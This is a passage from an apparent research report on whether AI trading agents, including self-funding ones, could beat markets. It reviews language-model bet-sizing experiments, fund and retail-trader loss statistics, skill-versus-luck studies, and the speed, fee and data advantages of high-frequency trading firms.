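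It is doubtful that copies of one model would make unrelated bets. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) warns that agents built on similar models and data may buy on the same signals and sell at the same moment, though it found no studies of the effect at scale. In one of DX Research Group's fleets, where every agent ran on the same model, 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour. However, when Barton and colleagues repeated a situation and required a trade, the two Qwen models they tested changed their choice of trade in 90 to 95% of cases. Even if agents buy different tokens, this may protect them less than it seems to, because most crypto tokens tend to fall together in a crash.

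### Whether language models size their bets well

The investment firm Elm Wealth tested this with a game, described in *When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich* (2024). In the original experiment, 118 young adults trained in finance received $50 each and saw front pages of the Wall Street Journal a day before publication, with any mention of market prices blacked out. They could bet on a rise or fall in US shares (the S&P 500 index) and 30-year government bonds, with leverage of up to 50 times. They traded on 15 days, one from each year from 2008 to 2022, chosen from the more volatile half of days. The players called the direction correctly 51.5% of the time and made 3.2% on average, and 16% lost everything.

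Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026) describes a test in which four language models played the same game ten times each, starting with $1 million in play money. The firm told them to act as a typical middle-aged, wealthy American investor whose bankroll was all of their financial wealth. It then repeated the test with longer-reasoning versions of three models, and again after telling the models to "read" *The Missing Billionaires*, a book on bet sizing by people at the firm.

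In the table, the hit ratio is the share of bets that got the direction right. The last column is k from the formulas above, which is the size of a model's bets as a multiple of the Kelly bet for the edge the model turned out to have. It is calculated as the variance of the model's daily returns divided by their mean.

| Version | Model | Hit ratio | Average leverage, shares / bonds | Average ending wealth | Multiple of Kelly |
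|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Claude | 60.7% | 10.8 / 7.8 | $2.59 million | 1.1 |
| Basic | ChatGPT | 54.3% | 6.9 / 5.6 | $1.47 million | 1.0 |
| Basic | Grok | 48.8% | 11.9 / 11.3 | $0.97 million | 2.7 |
| Basic | Gemini | 42.3% | 11.7 / 11.2 | $0.49 million | 15 |
| High reasoning | Claude | 67.9% | 5.2 / 3.8 | $3.34 million | 0.4 |
| High reasoning | ChatGPT | 62.6% | 6.1 / 5.3 | $2.76 million | 0.8 |
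| High reasoning | Gemini | 55.3% | 14.6 / 17.6 | $0.53 million | 3.4 |
| After the book | Claude | 65.3% | 1.7 / 1.1 | $1.37 million | 0.1 |
| After the book | ChatGPT | 61.5% | 1.1 / 1.0 | $1.20 million | 0.1 |
| After the book | Gemini | 57.9% | 3.3 / 3.7 | $1.30 million | 0.5 |
| After the book | Grok | 46.8% | 2.2 / 1.9 | $1.12 million | 0.4 |

Every model that bet more than twice the Kelly amount lost money, as the theory predicts, and every other model made money. The clearest case is Gemini's high-reasoning version, which averaged a return of 8.3% per trading day with a standard deviation of 53.3%. The average minus half the variance is about −6% a day. At that rate, a typical player would lose about 60% of the starting capital over 15 days, and Gemini lost 47%. Elm Wealth calculates that if Grok's basic version had cut all its bets by 60%, it would have finished with $1.27 million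 instead of taking a small loss.

Even the winners took more risk than their instructions called for. Elm Wealth puts γ, the measure of risk aversion in Merton's rule, at between 2 and 4 for a typical wealthy investor. With the same edge as Claude's basic version, such an investor would accept daily swings of 7.5 to 15% of capital, but the basic models had swings of about 20 to 40%. All four models explained the Kelly rule well when the firm asked them about bets on a biased coin, but they did not apply it when betting on shares and bonds.

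With the book, the models cut their leverage sharply while their hit ratios stayed about the same, and all four made a profit. Claude and ChatGPT arguably became too cautious, since both ended with much less than their high-reasoning versions did without the book. It therefore seems that an owner can improve an agent's bet sizing with instructions, or with a limit in the harness, the software that carries out the agent's orders.

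Five senior professionals, including the founder of a large hedge fund and the head of trading at a major bank, had played the original game. They got the direction right about 63% of the time, did not bet on about a third of the opportunities, and finished with 2.3 times their starting money on average. None went bust. The high-reasoning versions of Claude and ChatGPT got the direction right as often and made more money on average. That is impressive, but five people are a small sample, and one of them raised the group's average a lot by finishing with 5.6 times the starting amount.

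The models' hit ratios are weak evidence of an edge in real trading. The game used past dates, so a model may remember how markets reacted to a famous headline. Elm Wealth gave the models no market data and monitored the reasoning of all but Grok, but these precautions might not catch a vague memory. All ten rounds used the same 15 days, and at least some models played almost identically every time, so the rounds provide less evidence than ten independent tests would. With about 30 separate bets, a player guessing at random would often score between 41% and 59%. Claude's basic version scored barely above that range, and its high-reasoning version was more clearly above it. The game also had no trading costs and gave players the next day's newspaper, which real traders don't have.

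In *KellyBench* the models had no such help and had to stay disciplined over a whole season. Five models each played the season five times. All five lost money on average, and in six of the 25 runs the agent lost its entire bankroll. Nearly every model discussed Kelly's rule in its reasoning, but in nine runs the agent had no principled way of setting stakes, and in seven it wrote code for the rule and never used it. One of these agents, running on Kimi K2.5, accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a single match between Burnley and Luton.

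Better bet sizing would have slowed these losses but not produced a profit. Grady and colleagues attribute the results mainly to forecasts that were less accurate than the bookmakers' odds, which also included a margin of about 5%. Kelly's formula gives a stake of zero or less for a bet without an edge. One agent running on GPT-5.4 worked out that it could not beat the market and cut its stakes to pennies for the rest of the season. This protected its bankroll but would have left a self-funding agent with no income to pay for the model.

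## Trading records of fund managers and individual traders

Careful bet sizing cannot make up for an agent's lack of an edge, so it matters how common an edge is. People have been trying to beat the market for much longer than language models have, in some cases with records covering decades. The share of people who succeeded is a reasonable first guess at a new trader's chance of success when little else is known about that trader.

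### How often professionals beat an index

S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the S&P 500 index of large US companies, regularly counts how many professionally managed funds do worse than the index for their type of share. Its latest count, *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026), found that 67% of funds that pick large US shares trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026. The figure for 2025 was 79%.

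The share of funds that trail the market rises over longer periods, as fees add up and lucky years matter less. Swedroe's *Active Management's Persistent Failure* cites S&P's finding that 95.0% of US share funds trailed an index of the broad US market over the 20 years to 2025. That figure includes funds that closed during the period. Leaving them out would make the results look better than they were, since funds with poor results are more likely to close.

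S&P has an interest in this result because index funds pay to use its indexes. But the research firm Morningstar compared active funds with real index funds, which also charge fees, and reached a similar conclusion. According to InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive*, three-quarters of active funds trailed passive funds after ten years.

Fees only partly explain why most managers trail the index. Professional managers also run separate accounts for large institutions such as pension funds, and S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025* reports that 67% of those invested in large-company stocks trailed the S&P 500 in 2025 before fees. Sharpe's arithmetic implies that active investors as a group match the market before costs, but more than half of them can still trail it. The largest companies' stocks did better than those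 of smaller ones in 2025, so a manager who held a smaller share of them than the index did was likely to fall behind.

Managers did better in some less closely watched markets. In the first half of 2026, only 35% of US-based funds that invest in small foreign companies trailed their index. Ganti and colleagues point out that this index had risen only 6%, less than the indexes for larger foreign companies, so a manager could beat it by buying shares in some larger companies. A fund that beats its index this way has a different beta from the index and may have no skill, so the 35% figure is weak evidence that an agent could profit by looking for obscure opportunities.

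### Whether winners keep winning

A fund that wins through skill should tend to win again. *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, tracked the 334 large-company funds that had above-average results in 2021. Only 15 of them (4.5%) stayed in the top half in each of the next four years. If results were coin flips, the expected number would be about 21 (6.25%).

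The result was much better over three years. Of the funds in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there in both 2024 and 2025, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Taken alone, this looks like strong evidence of skill.

Of the large-company funds that ranked in the top quarter from 2020 to 2022, only 6% ranked there from 2023 to 2025, compared with 49% of the funds that had ranked in the bottom quarter. Most managers probably kept buying the same kinds of shares, and different kinds began to perform well. An agent that does well for a year in a rising crypto market could similarly do badly when the market changes.

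Mark Carhart had found a similar explanation in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (1997), which covered US share funds from 1962 to 1993. The best-performing tenth of funds in one year beat the worst tenth by about eight percentage points the next year. More than half of this gap came from the size of the companies they held and from momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising for a while. The best funds happened to hold shares that had done well the year before. Differences in fees and trading costs explained some of the rest. The main result left unexplained was that the worst funds kept doing so badly.

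### Telling skill from luck

Even a long winning record may belong to the luckiest of several thousand managers. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, worked out what records luck alone would produce. They studied 3,156 actively managed US share funds between January 1984 and September 2006, and estimated each fund's alpha with the regression

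$$R_{it} - R_{ft} = a_i + b_i(R_{Mt} - R_{ft}) + s_i\,SMB_t + h_i\,HML_t + e_{it}$$

The left side is fund i's return in month t minus the risk-free rate. The terms with b, s and h on the right are the parts of that return due to exposure to the whole market, to small companies and to companies with low share prices relative to book value. The alpha, a, is the average monthly return that these exposures don't explain, and e is the random remainder.

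Fama and French then subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns, which gave them imaginary funds with the same ups and downs as the real ones but a true alpha of exactly zero. They drew 273 months at random from the 273 in the sample, with repeats allowed, and estimated every fund's alpha again from those months. They used the same months for every fund, so funds that normally rose and fell together still did. Some of the imaginary funds looked very good and others very bad, purely by luck. Fama and French repeated this 10,000 times to see how good the best funds usually looked when no fund had any alpha.

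They ranked the funds by t-statistic, which is the estimated alpha divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. A fund that beats its benchmark steadily therefore ranks above one that beats it by the same amount erratically. The table compares the real funds with the average simulation.

| Rank among all funds | Luck alone | Real funds, after expenses | Real funds, before expenses |
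|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | −1.32 | −2.34 | −1.72 |
| 50th percentile | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After expenses, the real funds did worse than the simulated ones at nearly every rank. In about 90% of the simulations, the fund at the 90th percentile had a better t-statistic than the real fund at that rank. A typical real fund there had still beaten its benchmark by more than 3.3% a year over its whole time in the sample, enough to make its manager seem highly skilled. Only about the top 3% of real funds did as well as luck would predict if every manager had just enough skill to cover costs.

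Before expenses, the best funds did better than luck would predict and the worst did worse. Some managers therefore have skill, and others make consistently bad choices. Fama and French estimate that about one manager in six has a true alpha above 1.25% a year before expenses, and about one in 40 has an alpha above 2.5%. An agent with an alpha of 2.5% would need $40,000 in capital to earn $1,000 a year from its skill.

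Other economists have found more skill. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017) describe an earlier study by Robert Kosowski and co-authors of 1,788 US funds between 1975 and 2002. Luck alone would have given nine of these funds an alpha of 10% a year over five years, but 29 achieved it. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested Kosowski's method and Fama and French's on simulated funds whose true skill they knew. Kosowski's method often indicated skill in funds that had none, while Fama and French's often failed to detect real skill because it produced too many extreme results for funds with short histories. With that problem corrected, the evidence for skill falls between the two studies' findings.

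Laurent Barras and co-authors used a third method to estimate that only 0.6% of US funds beat the market after expenses and that 75% had zero alpha. This method has the same weakness as Fama and French's. *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* shows that it labels 65% of funds with a true alpha of plus or minus 2% as having zero alpha. The exact share of skilled managers is therefore uncertain, though none of these studies suggests that most managers can beat the market after costs.

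### Skill that investors never see

Jonathan Berk and Richard Green argued in 2004 that poor returns to investors don't prove that managers lack skill. Suppose a manager can beat the market by 4% a year with $100 million, but only by 1% with $1 billion, because larger orders move prices further. The fund charges 1%. Investors notice the good returns and add money until the fund reaches $1 billion. From then on, investors earn only the market return, and the manager's skill is reflected in the fund's size and the $10 million a year it brings in fees.

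Fama and French object that this model predicts zero alpha after costs, whereas most funds in their sample had negative alpha. They found that the best results before expenses were weaker among large funds than in the full sample, as the model would suggest. But the worst results were no better among large funds, so they hesitated to conclude that size was the cause.

If Berk and Green are even partly right, the returns that fund investors receive understate what a small agent could earn. An agent that trades its own capital pays no management fee and has no outside investors who keep adding money until its advantage disappears. Fund returns before expenses are therefore a better comparison, although the agent must pay for its own computing.

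### The Medallion fund

The best-known exception to these poor results is the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, a firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons. Gregory Zuckerman reports in *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) that the fund earned an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after fees between 1988 and 2018. Luck is an implausible explanation for returns that high over three decades. Medallion trades by computer program, so its record shows that software can beat the market by a wide margin for a long time.

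Renaissance's Medallion fund had only a tiny edge on each trade. Zuckerman quotes Robert Mercer, who helped run the firm, as saying it was right on 50.75% of its trades. To turn this into a large return, Renaissance held thousands of positions at once, borrowed many times its own capital and kept its trading costs very low. It employed mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists who spent years collecting and cleaning price data. It also limited Medallion to around $10 billion by paying out profits, and eventually excluded nearly all outside investors.

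Even with its own data and staff, Renaissance has not been able to repeat Medallion's success when trading more slowly with more money. Its larger fund for outside investors, which holds shares for longer, lost about a fifth of its value in 2020, while Medallion had one of its best years.

The size limit would not affect an agent with a few thousand dollars. But the agent would pay higher trading costs than Renaissance, and at 50.75% accuracy those costs would easily exceed its edge.

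### Individual investors and day traders

Individuals have done worse than fund managers, mostly because they trade too much. In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), Brad Barber and Terrance Odean examined the accounts of 66,465 US households at a discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The average household earned 16.4% a year, and the fifth that traded most earned 11.4%, while the market returned 17.9%. Heavy and light traders had similar returns before costs, but heavy traders lost a large part of theirs because they paid commissions and spreads so often.

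Day traders, who buy and sell within the same day, give a better idea of how rare lasting skill is. In *The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill* (2014), Barber, Odean, Yi-Tsung Lee and Yu-Jane Liu studied all day traders on the Taiwanese stock market from 1992 to 2006. Each year they ranked traders by returns and followed them through the next year. The top 500 went on to earn 0.38% a day after fees, far too much to be luck. But fewer than 1% of day traders could reliably make a profit.

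*Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (Patankar and Rath, 2026) reviews a study by Fernando Chague, Rodrigo De-Losso and Bruno Giovannetti of people who took up day trading in stock-index futures in Brazil. Of those who kept at it for more than 300 days, 97% lost money and only 1.1% earned more than the Brazilian minimum wage. Their results did not improve with longer practice.

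The table lists other loss rates that Patankar and Rath collected, along with their own figure for India. Contracts for difference (CFDs) are leveraged bets with a broker on whether a price will rise or fall.

| Traders | Share who lost money | Period or detail |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, CFDs | 68% | One year |
| United States, currency trading | About 67% | Typical quarter |
| South Korea, day traders in index futures | About 75% | After fees |
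| United Kingdom, CFDs | 82% | Regulator's analysis from 2016 |
| European Union, CFDs | 74–89% | Average losses of €1,600 to €29,000 |
| India, share and index derivatives | 87.7% | Year to March 2026 |
| France, CFDs and currency trading | 89% | Four years |
| Brazil, day traders in index futures | 97% | More than 300 days of trading |

These rates are not directly comparable because they cover different products and periods. A trader with no edge has a fair chance of a profitable quarter but a much smaller chance of four profitable years, so short periods make traders look better. The same applies to trading agents, whose owners often publish results that cover only weeks.

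### Seven million losing traders in India

The largest of these studies, by Patankar and Rath of India's securities regulator, SEBI, covers 7.9 million people who traded derivatives through 15 large brokers in the year to March 2026. They made up about 90% of all individual traders in that market, and nearly all of them traded options. An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price until a set date, and it expires worthless if the market price never makes that right worth using.

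The average trader lost about ₹117,000, or roughly $1,300. Trading costs made up about ₹32,000 of this, and the rest, nearly three-quarters, came from the trades themselves. After costs, 87.7% of traders lost money, and 82.1% would have lost money even without them.

Experienced traders were about as likely to lose money as newcomers. Of the people who had traded in an earlier year, 87.7% lost money, compared with 87.8% of newcomers. The experienced traders lost more than twice as much on average because they placed larger bets. According to Open's *SEBI F&O Loss Study Explained*, about 90% of those who lost money two years in a row and kept trading lost money again the next year. This is close to the loss rate for all traders, so past losses were little help in predicting who would lose again.

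Traders who held less than ₹100,000 in shares and funds did especially badly, accounting for 51% of the trading but 70% of the losses over two years. Most traders who made a profit made a small one. Only 1.1% of all traders made more than ₹100,000 (about $1,150) over the two years. An agent that cost $1,000 a year to run would have needed to make $2,000 in that time to break even.

Results also differed between futures and options. About 66% of futures traders lost money. As a group, futures traders tended to gain when the Indian share market rose and lose when it fell. Options traders lost in almost every quarter. Between April and June 2025 the market rose about 9%, and futures traders made ₹20.5 billion while options traders lost ₹189 billion. The futures traders' gains in such a quarter are largely beta, meaning returns from the market's overall rise, which an index fund would have provided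 more cheaply.

Individual traders lost money mainly to professionals. Before costs, individuals lost ₹722 billion in the year to March 2026, while firms trading with their own money made ₹445 billion and foreign investment funds made ₹139 billion. Firms and funds that used algorithms earned 99% of those profits.

Using an algorithm was not enough to make a trader profitable, however. The exchanges' records flag about 15% of individual traders as having used one, and over two years these traders accounted for 30% of individuals' losses before costs. This is weak evidence about home-made trading programs, because the flag also covers people whose broker automatically closed their positions at the end of the day. But Patankar and Rath report no evidence that automation made individuals profitable as a group.

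### Losses in crypto

Losses on crypto apps depended more on when people bought. In *Crypto Shocks and Retail Losses* (2023), Giulio Cornelli and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements used download records to estimate when people around the world started using crypto apps. They assumed that each new user then bought $100 of bitcoin every month. By December 2022, the median user would have put in $900 and lost $431 of it. Most people had downloaded an app when the price was already high. During the crashes of 2022, large holders sold bitcoin while smaller ones bought.

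Cornelli and colleagues estimated this without seeing anyone's account, and their estimate stops near a low point in bitcoin's price. Bitcoin passed $100,000 two years later, so users who held on would have made a large profit. An agent that had to sell bitcoin every month to pay for its servers could not have waited for the price to recover.

### What it would cost to find a winner

The best Taiwanese day traders and the Medallion fund show that some traders have a real and lasting edge, but such traders are hard to identify. Suppose an owner tests 1,000 trading agents and, as in Taiwan, 1% of them have an edge. Eight of the ten good agents pass the test, but so do 5% of the others, about 50 agents, by luck. Only eight of the 58 that pass can be expected to make money.

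A stricter test takes longer and costs more. An agent whose trades are right 50.75% of the time, like Medallion's, needs about 18,000 unrelated trades before its hit rate is two standard errors above 50%. At the prices DX Research Group paid per decision, 18,000 decisions would cost about $360 with the cheap model and $8,800 with the expensive one. Testing all 1,000 agents would cost at least $360,000, even with simulated trades. An agent with a larger edge would need far fewer trades, but the human records suggest that large edges are even rarer.

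Software owners have the advantage that they can copy a profitable agent at once, which nobody can do with a skilled day trader. The search for a profitable agent therefore has to succeed only once, and the owner could spread its cost over many copies, as long as the market has room for all of them. A self-funding agent that starts with a few thousand dollars could not pay for such a search.

### Which human weaknesses an agent would share

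Human traders' results partly reflect weaknesses that a program need not have. Barber and Odean blame excessive trading on overconfidence. Many people like bets with a small chance of a large win, which may help explain why 59% of the trading in Indian index options took place on the day they expired. People also get tired or raise their stakes after a loss to win the money back.

An agent doesn't get tired, and the software around it can enforce limits that people tend to abandon. Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, using four crypto agents built by their own company, Hygentra AI. People wrote each agent's strategy and risk rules. Between February and August 2026 the agents closed 2,627 positions, most of them simulated at live prices. About 97.5% of the money lost on losing trades was within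 the limits the agents had declared in advance, and the agents did not take larger risks after losses.

One of the four still lost money. It followed a momentum strategy and made 1,507 trades, more than the other three combined, with an average loss of 0.043% per trade after fees. Opening and closing a position incurred a 0.09% fee, so its trades made a small average profit before fees, much as Barber and Odean's heavy traders lost their returns to costs. It was right on 42.5% of its trades and needed to be right on about 44.7% to break even.

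The most profitable agent made an average of 0.84% per trade, but on only 178 trades. Three-quarters of these were bets on falling prices, in a period when the market at one point fell 29%, so part of the profit may have come from the market's decline rather than the agent's skill. The study comes from a company that sells trading agents. Its results are averages per trade, which do not show how an account would have grown.

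Language models can also be overconfident, as their oversized bets in Elm Wealth's game showed. An owner can keep an agent away from options and obscure tokens, but an agent that chooses its own markets may favor them because it needs a very high return on a small bankroll to cover its bills.

Discipline alone would bring an agent up to roughly the market return minus its costs. To do better, it needs an edge, and it is in much the same position as an individual trader, with similar fees and spreads and the same adverse selection from professional firms. It must also pay for the computing it uses to make decisions, an expense that human traders don't have and that these loss statistics therefore leave out.

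The comparison with human traders is less reliable where agents can do things that individuals cannot, such as reading thousands of company reports a day or watching hundreds of small markets at once. Human trading records provide little evidence of how much these abilities are worth. However, most of the people in these records were competing with far better-equipped firms, as an agent with a rented model and a small bankroll would be.

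## Advantages of established quantitative and high-frequency firms

The money that individual traders lost in Indian derivatives went mostly to firms that trade by computer. Such firms operate on most large markets, so an agent will often trade against them.

### How the firms make money

Many of these firms are market makers, which offer to buy and sell the same asset throughout the day and earn the bid-ask spread. If a market maker buys 1,000 shares at $100.00 and sells them a moment later at $100.01, it makes $10. Market makers repeat this across thousands of shares, bonds, options and currencies. Their main risk is that the price moves before they can sell what they have bought.

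Sen (2026) of Reuters reports that Jane Street, the largest of these firms, had net trading revenue of $39.6 billion in 2025, more than JPMorgan Chase. That figure overstates what Jane Street earned from trading because it includes gains on its stakes in private companies such as Anthropic. Its rivals Hudson River Trading and Citadel Securities each took in a little over $12 billion. After operating costs, Citadel Securities had about $6.5 billion in earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation, according to Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026).

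### A race for an outdated price

Suppose a share trades on two exchanges, A and B, and market makers on both bid $100.00 and ask $100.01. A large order on A buys every share offered at $100.01, and the bid and ask there rise to $100.02 and $100.03. On B, a market maker's offer to sell 300 shares at $100.01 is now out of date, or "stale". Anyone who buys those shares on B and sells them on A at $100.02 makes a cent per share, or $3.

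Several firms see the change on A at almost the same time. The market maker on B tries to cancel its offer, while the others send orders to buy. Exchange B processes the messages one at a time. If a buy order comes first, its sender gets the shares and the market maker loses $3. If the cancellation comes first, nobody gains. Either way, the exchange tells the other firms they were too late.

In latency arbitrage, a firm profits by acting on public news before other traders can. Latency is the delay before a trader's message reaches the exchange. This differs from the adverse selection in Glosten and Milgrom's model, which arises because some traders have private information. Even if every firm received the news at the same instant, the exchange would still have to process one message first, so being slightly faster is always an advantage.

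Ordinary market records list completed trades and cancellations but not failed attempts, so they don't show who lost a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used the London Stock Exchange's complete message records to identify the losers. The records contained about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015 and covered the 350 largest British companies. They counted a race when at least two traders tried to take or cancel the same offer, at least one succeeded and at least one failed, and the messages came too close together for one trader to be reacting to another.

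The average stock among the 100 largest companies had 537 races a day, about one a minute. These races lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for 22% of the value traded. The average race was worth only about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner's trade was at a loss one second later.

Six firms won 82% of the races to take or cancel stale offers. They also lost 87% of the races, since they were competing mainly with each other. In about 90% of races, someone took the stale offer before its owner could cancel it. Traders outside the top six owned 58% of the offers taken in races but took only about 20%. An agent that posts offers on such a market would be in this slower group. In the model Aquilina and colleagues use, a slow trader whose offer becomes stale always loses the race to cancel it.

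Races also raise costs for traders who never take part, because market makers widen their spreads to cover the losses. The study estimates this added cost at about 0.5 basis points of the value traded, and finds that an exchange that eliminated the races would make trading about 17% cheaper. It could do this by collecting orders for a moment and processing them as a batch. Extrapolating to all the world's stock markets gives race profits of about $5 billion a year. This is far less than the combined revenue of the three firms above, so even if races in futures and currencies added several billion more, most of that revenue must come from other sources.

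### How far behind a language model is

The table compares the winning margins in London with other delays. Each margin is the time between the first successful message and the first failed one. The signal times are calculated from the speed of light, which is about a third lower in glass fibre than in air. A microsecond is a millionth of a second.

| Event | Time in microseconds |
|---|---|
| Most common winning margin | 5–10 |
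| Fastest reaction to a message from the exchange | 29 |
| Average winning margin | 79 |
| Signal through 50 km of fibre | 250 |
| Signal from Chicago to the New York area by microwave | About 4,000 |
| The same distance through fibre | About 6,000 |
| Short answer from a language model | Roughly 1,000,000 |
| Answer after long reasoning | Tens of millions or more |

A model that answers in one second takes more than 12,000 times as long as the average winning margin. An agent in a data centre 50 km from the exchange would lose most races even if it could decide instantly. Firms therefore pay to keep their computers in the exchange's building (co-location) and to send prices between cities by microwave. They also build trading rules directly into chips, which react faster than ordinary software. The London data are from 2015, and the firms have probably become faster since.

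A trader's speed matters mainly relative to its rivals' speed. Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017), in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, measured the delays of high-frequency firms and found that differences in relative speed accounted for large differences in trading performance. When a firm moved up the speed ranking by upgrading its co-location service, its results improved. They also found that speed helps firms manage risk, not just act on news first. An AI agent that cut its response time from ten seconds to one would gain nothing in races against these firms, because it would still come last.

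An earlier version of *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* reported that new firms were typically slower, earned less and were more likely to leave the market. The industry did not become less concentrated over the five years of the study. The new firms were specialist trading firms, so an AI agent on a rented server would start from a much worse position.

### Fees, private orders, data and credit

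Many exchanges charge traders who accept an existing order and pay a rebate to those who posted it. Suppose the charge is 0.3 cents a share, the rebate is 0.2 cents a share and the spread is one cent. A market maker that buys and sells 1,000 shares through its own posted orders earns $10 from the spread and $4 in rebates, while an agent that does the same at the quoted prices pays $10 for the spread and $6 in fees. Exchanges usually keep their best rates for the customers that trade most, so a small agent cannot get them.

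Large market makers also trade with many customers privately. In the United States, Citadel Securities and Virtu, a smaller listed rival, pay retail brokers to send them customer orders. A note in Virtu's accounts, *Geographic Information and Business Segments*, describes the firm trading directly with clients and using exchanges as a supplement.

These private orders are valuable because small investors seldom know more than the dealer. In the earlier example of a share worth either $110 or $90, the dealer had to ask $102 to break even because one customer in five knew the true value. If only one in 20 knew, the dealer would break even at $100.50. A firm that buys access to such customers could sell to them at $101.50, 50 cents below the public price, and still make an average of $1 per share.

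This leaves everyone else with worse prices. If half of the uninformed customers leave the exchange, informed customers make up a third of those who remain, and the public asking price, which an agent would pay when buying, rises from $102 to $103.33.

Professional firms also buy information. Exchanges sell direct price feeds that are faster than the public ones, and specialist companies sell data such as records of card spending. A fund that manages $1 billion can spend $1 million a year on data, or 0.1% of its capital, while the same data would cost an agent with $10,000 a hundred times its capital.

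The firms can borrow on a scale that no agent can match. Jane Street sold $14.6 billion of bonds in August 2026 to buyers that included some of the world's largest asset managers. An agent without a legal identity cannot sell bonds. It can get leverage through perpetual futures, but funding can cost about 11% a year, and the exchange can liquidate its position within minutes of a sharp fall in price. Bondholders normally cannot demand repayment before the bond matures.

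### Why thousands of small bets are safer than a few

In 1989 the investment researcher Richard Grinold published a formula that he called the fundamental law of active management. In a simplified form it is

$$\text{Sharpe ratio} \approx IC \times \sqrt{N}$$

where N is the number of independent bets in a year and IC, the information coefficient, measures the skill in each one. It is the correlation between a trader's forecasts and what happens, so it is 0 for guesses and 1 for perfect foresight. For bets that win or lose the same amount, it equals twice the hit rate minus one. A trader who is right 55% of the time therefore has an IC of 0.1.

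The square root arises because average profit grows faster with the number of bets than the swings caused by luck. If each bet wins or loses about $1, N bets make an average profit of N × IC dollars. Wins and losses partly cancel, so the typical swing around that average is only √N dollars. Dividing the profit by the swing gives IC × √N.

A trader who is right 55% of the time needs 100 independent bets a year to reach a Sharpe ratio of 1. At the 50.75% hit rate of Renaissance's Medallion fund, a trader needs about 4,400. Aquilina and colleagues cite a similar figure for Virtu, whose chief executive said 51 to 52% of its trades were profitable. If a firm wins 51.5% of its bets, and wins and losses are the same size, it will lose money on about 38% of days with 100 bets a day and about one day in 740 with 10,000.

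A tiny edge can produce very steady profits. Before going public, Virtu disclosed in 2014 that it had lost money on only one of its previous 1,238 trading days. AllInvestView's *Virtu Financial, Inc. Earnings Recaps* (2026) puts Virtu's adjusted trading income at $12.9 million a day in the first quarter of 2026.

*Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) reports that July 2026 was the firm's first losing month in about a decade. Part of the loss came from large bets on Asian shares and from its stake in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had bet heavily on AI companies. Meanwhile, a partner wrote in an internal note that the firm's short-term trading seemed "more profitable than ever". Jane Street could absorb the loss because it had still taken in more than $40 billion that year. An agent that lost a similar share of its capital would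 have no other income to pay its bills.

An agent can make thousands of bets too. DX Research Group paid 2 cents per decision for its cheap model, so 4,400 decisions would cost $88. But the law helps only if each bet makes money after costs. Bitcoin typically moves by about 0.5% in an hour, so an agent with Medallion's 50.75% hit rate would make an average of 0.0075% per hourly bet before costs. The crypto agents that Naja and colleagues tested paid 0.09% to open and close a position. An agent paying that much would need to be right 59% of the time to break even, so making more bets at Medallion's hit rate would increase its losses.

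The bets also have to be independent. If every pair of bets has a correlation of ρ, N bets reduce risk only as much as this many independent ones:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Even a correlation of 0.05 between bets makes 1,000 of them equivalent to about 20 independent ones. Trading firms reduce the correlation by hedging, for example by selling index futures against the shares they hold, so that a general fall in the market hardly affects them. An agent holding many crypto tokens could hedge with perpetual futures, but it would pay more in fees and perhaps in funding payments.

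### Writing fast programs and trading slowly

A language model can write a conventional program to trade in its place, then check the results once a day and revise the code. The program can react in well under a millisecond, and each extra decision costs almost nothing. This removes two of the agent's disadvantages, the delay and the expense of running the model for each trade.

An AI trading agent is also less dependent on expensive staff. Quartz (2026) reports that Jane Street paid about $2.68 million per employee in 2025, and Aquilina and colleagues suggest that skilled people may be the most important resource in the race for speed. If a rented model can do part of that work for a few thousand dollars, small traders gain more from it than they did from earlier trading technology.

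Even with a well-written program, an agent would have a slower connection and pay higher fees than established firms. Some crypto exchanges use commercial cloud servers, so an agent could rent a machine close to them, but established firms can do the same. The program also needs a profitable strategy, and the forecasting software that models wrote for themselves in *KellyBench* did not provide one.

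An agent can instead avoid races by trading slowly. Suppose it has $10,000 and pays the London study's implied tax of about 0.5 basis points on each trade. Trading its whole bankroll eight times a day would cost it roughly $1,000 a year in tax, while doing so once a month would cost about $6. A model that takes a minute to read a company report loses little if it plans to hold the shares for three months.

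Races are also much rarer in the shares of smaller companies. In the London data, the largest 100 companies averaged 537 races a day each, while the next 250 averaged 70, and a quarter of those 250 had almost none. This fits the argument that small traders have their best chance where profits are too small to attract large firms.

An agent that trades slowly still competes with professionals. Sen reported in May 2026 that strategies in which Jane Street holds positions for several minutes to days had boosted its latest results. An agent that holds positions for months competes with hedge funds that have analysts and purchased data, and it makes fewer bets. With four independent bets a year, it would need an information coefficient of 0.5, or a hit rate of 75%, to reach a Sharpe ratio of 1. With a more plausible hit rate of 55%, it would have to find 100 independent bets a year to reach the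 same ratio.

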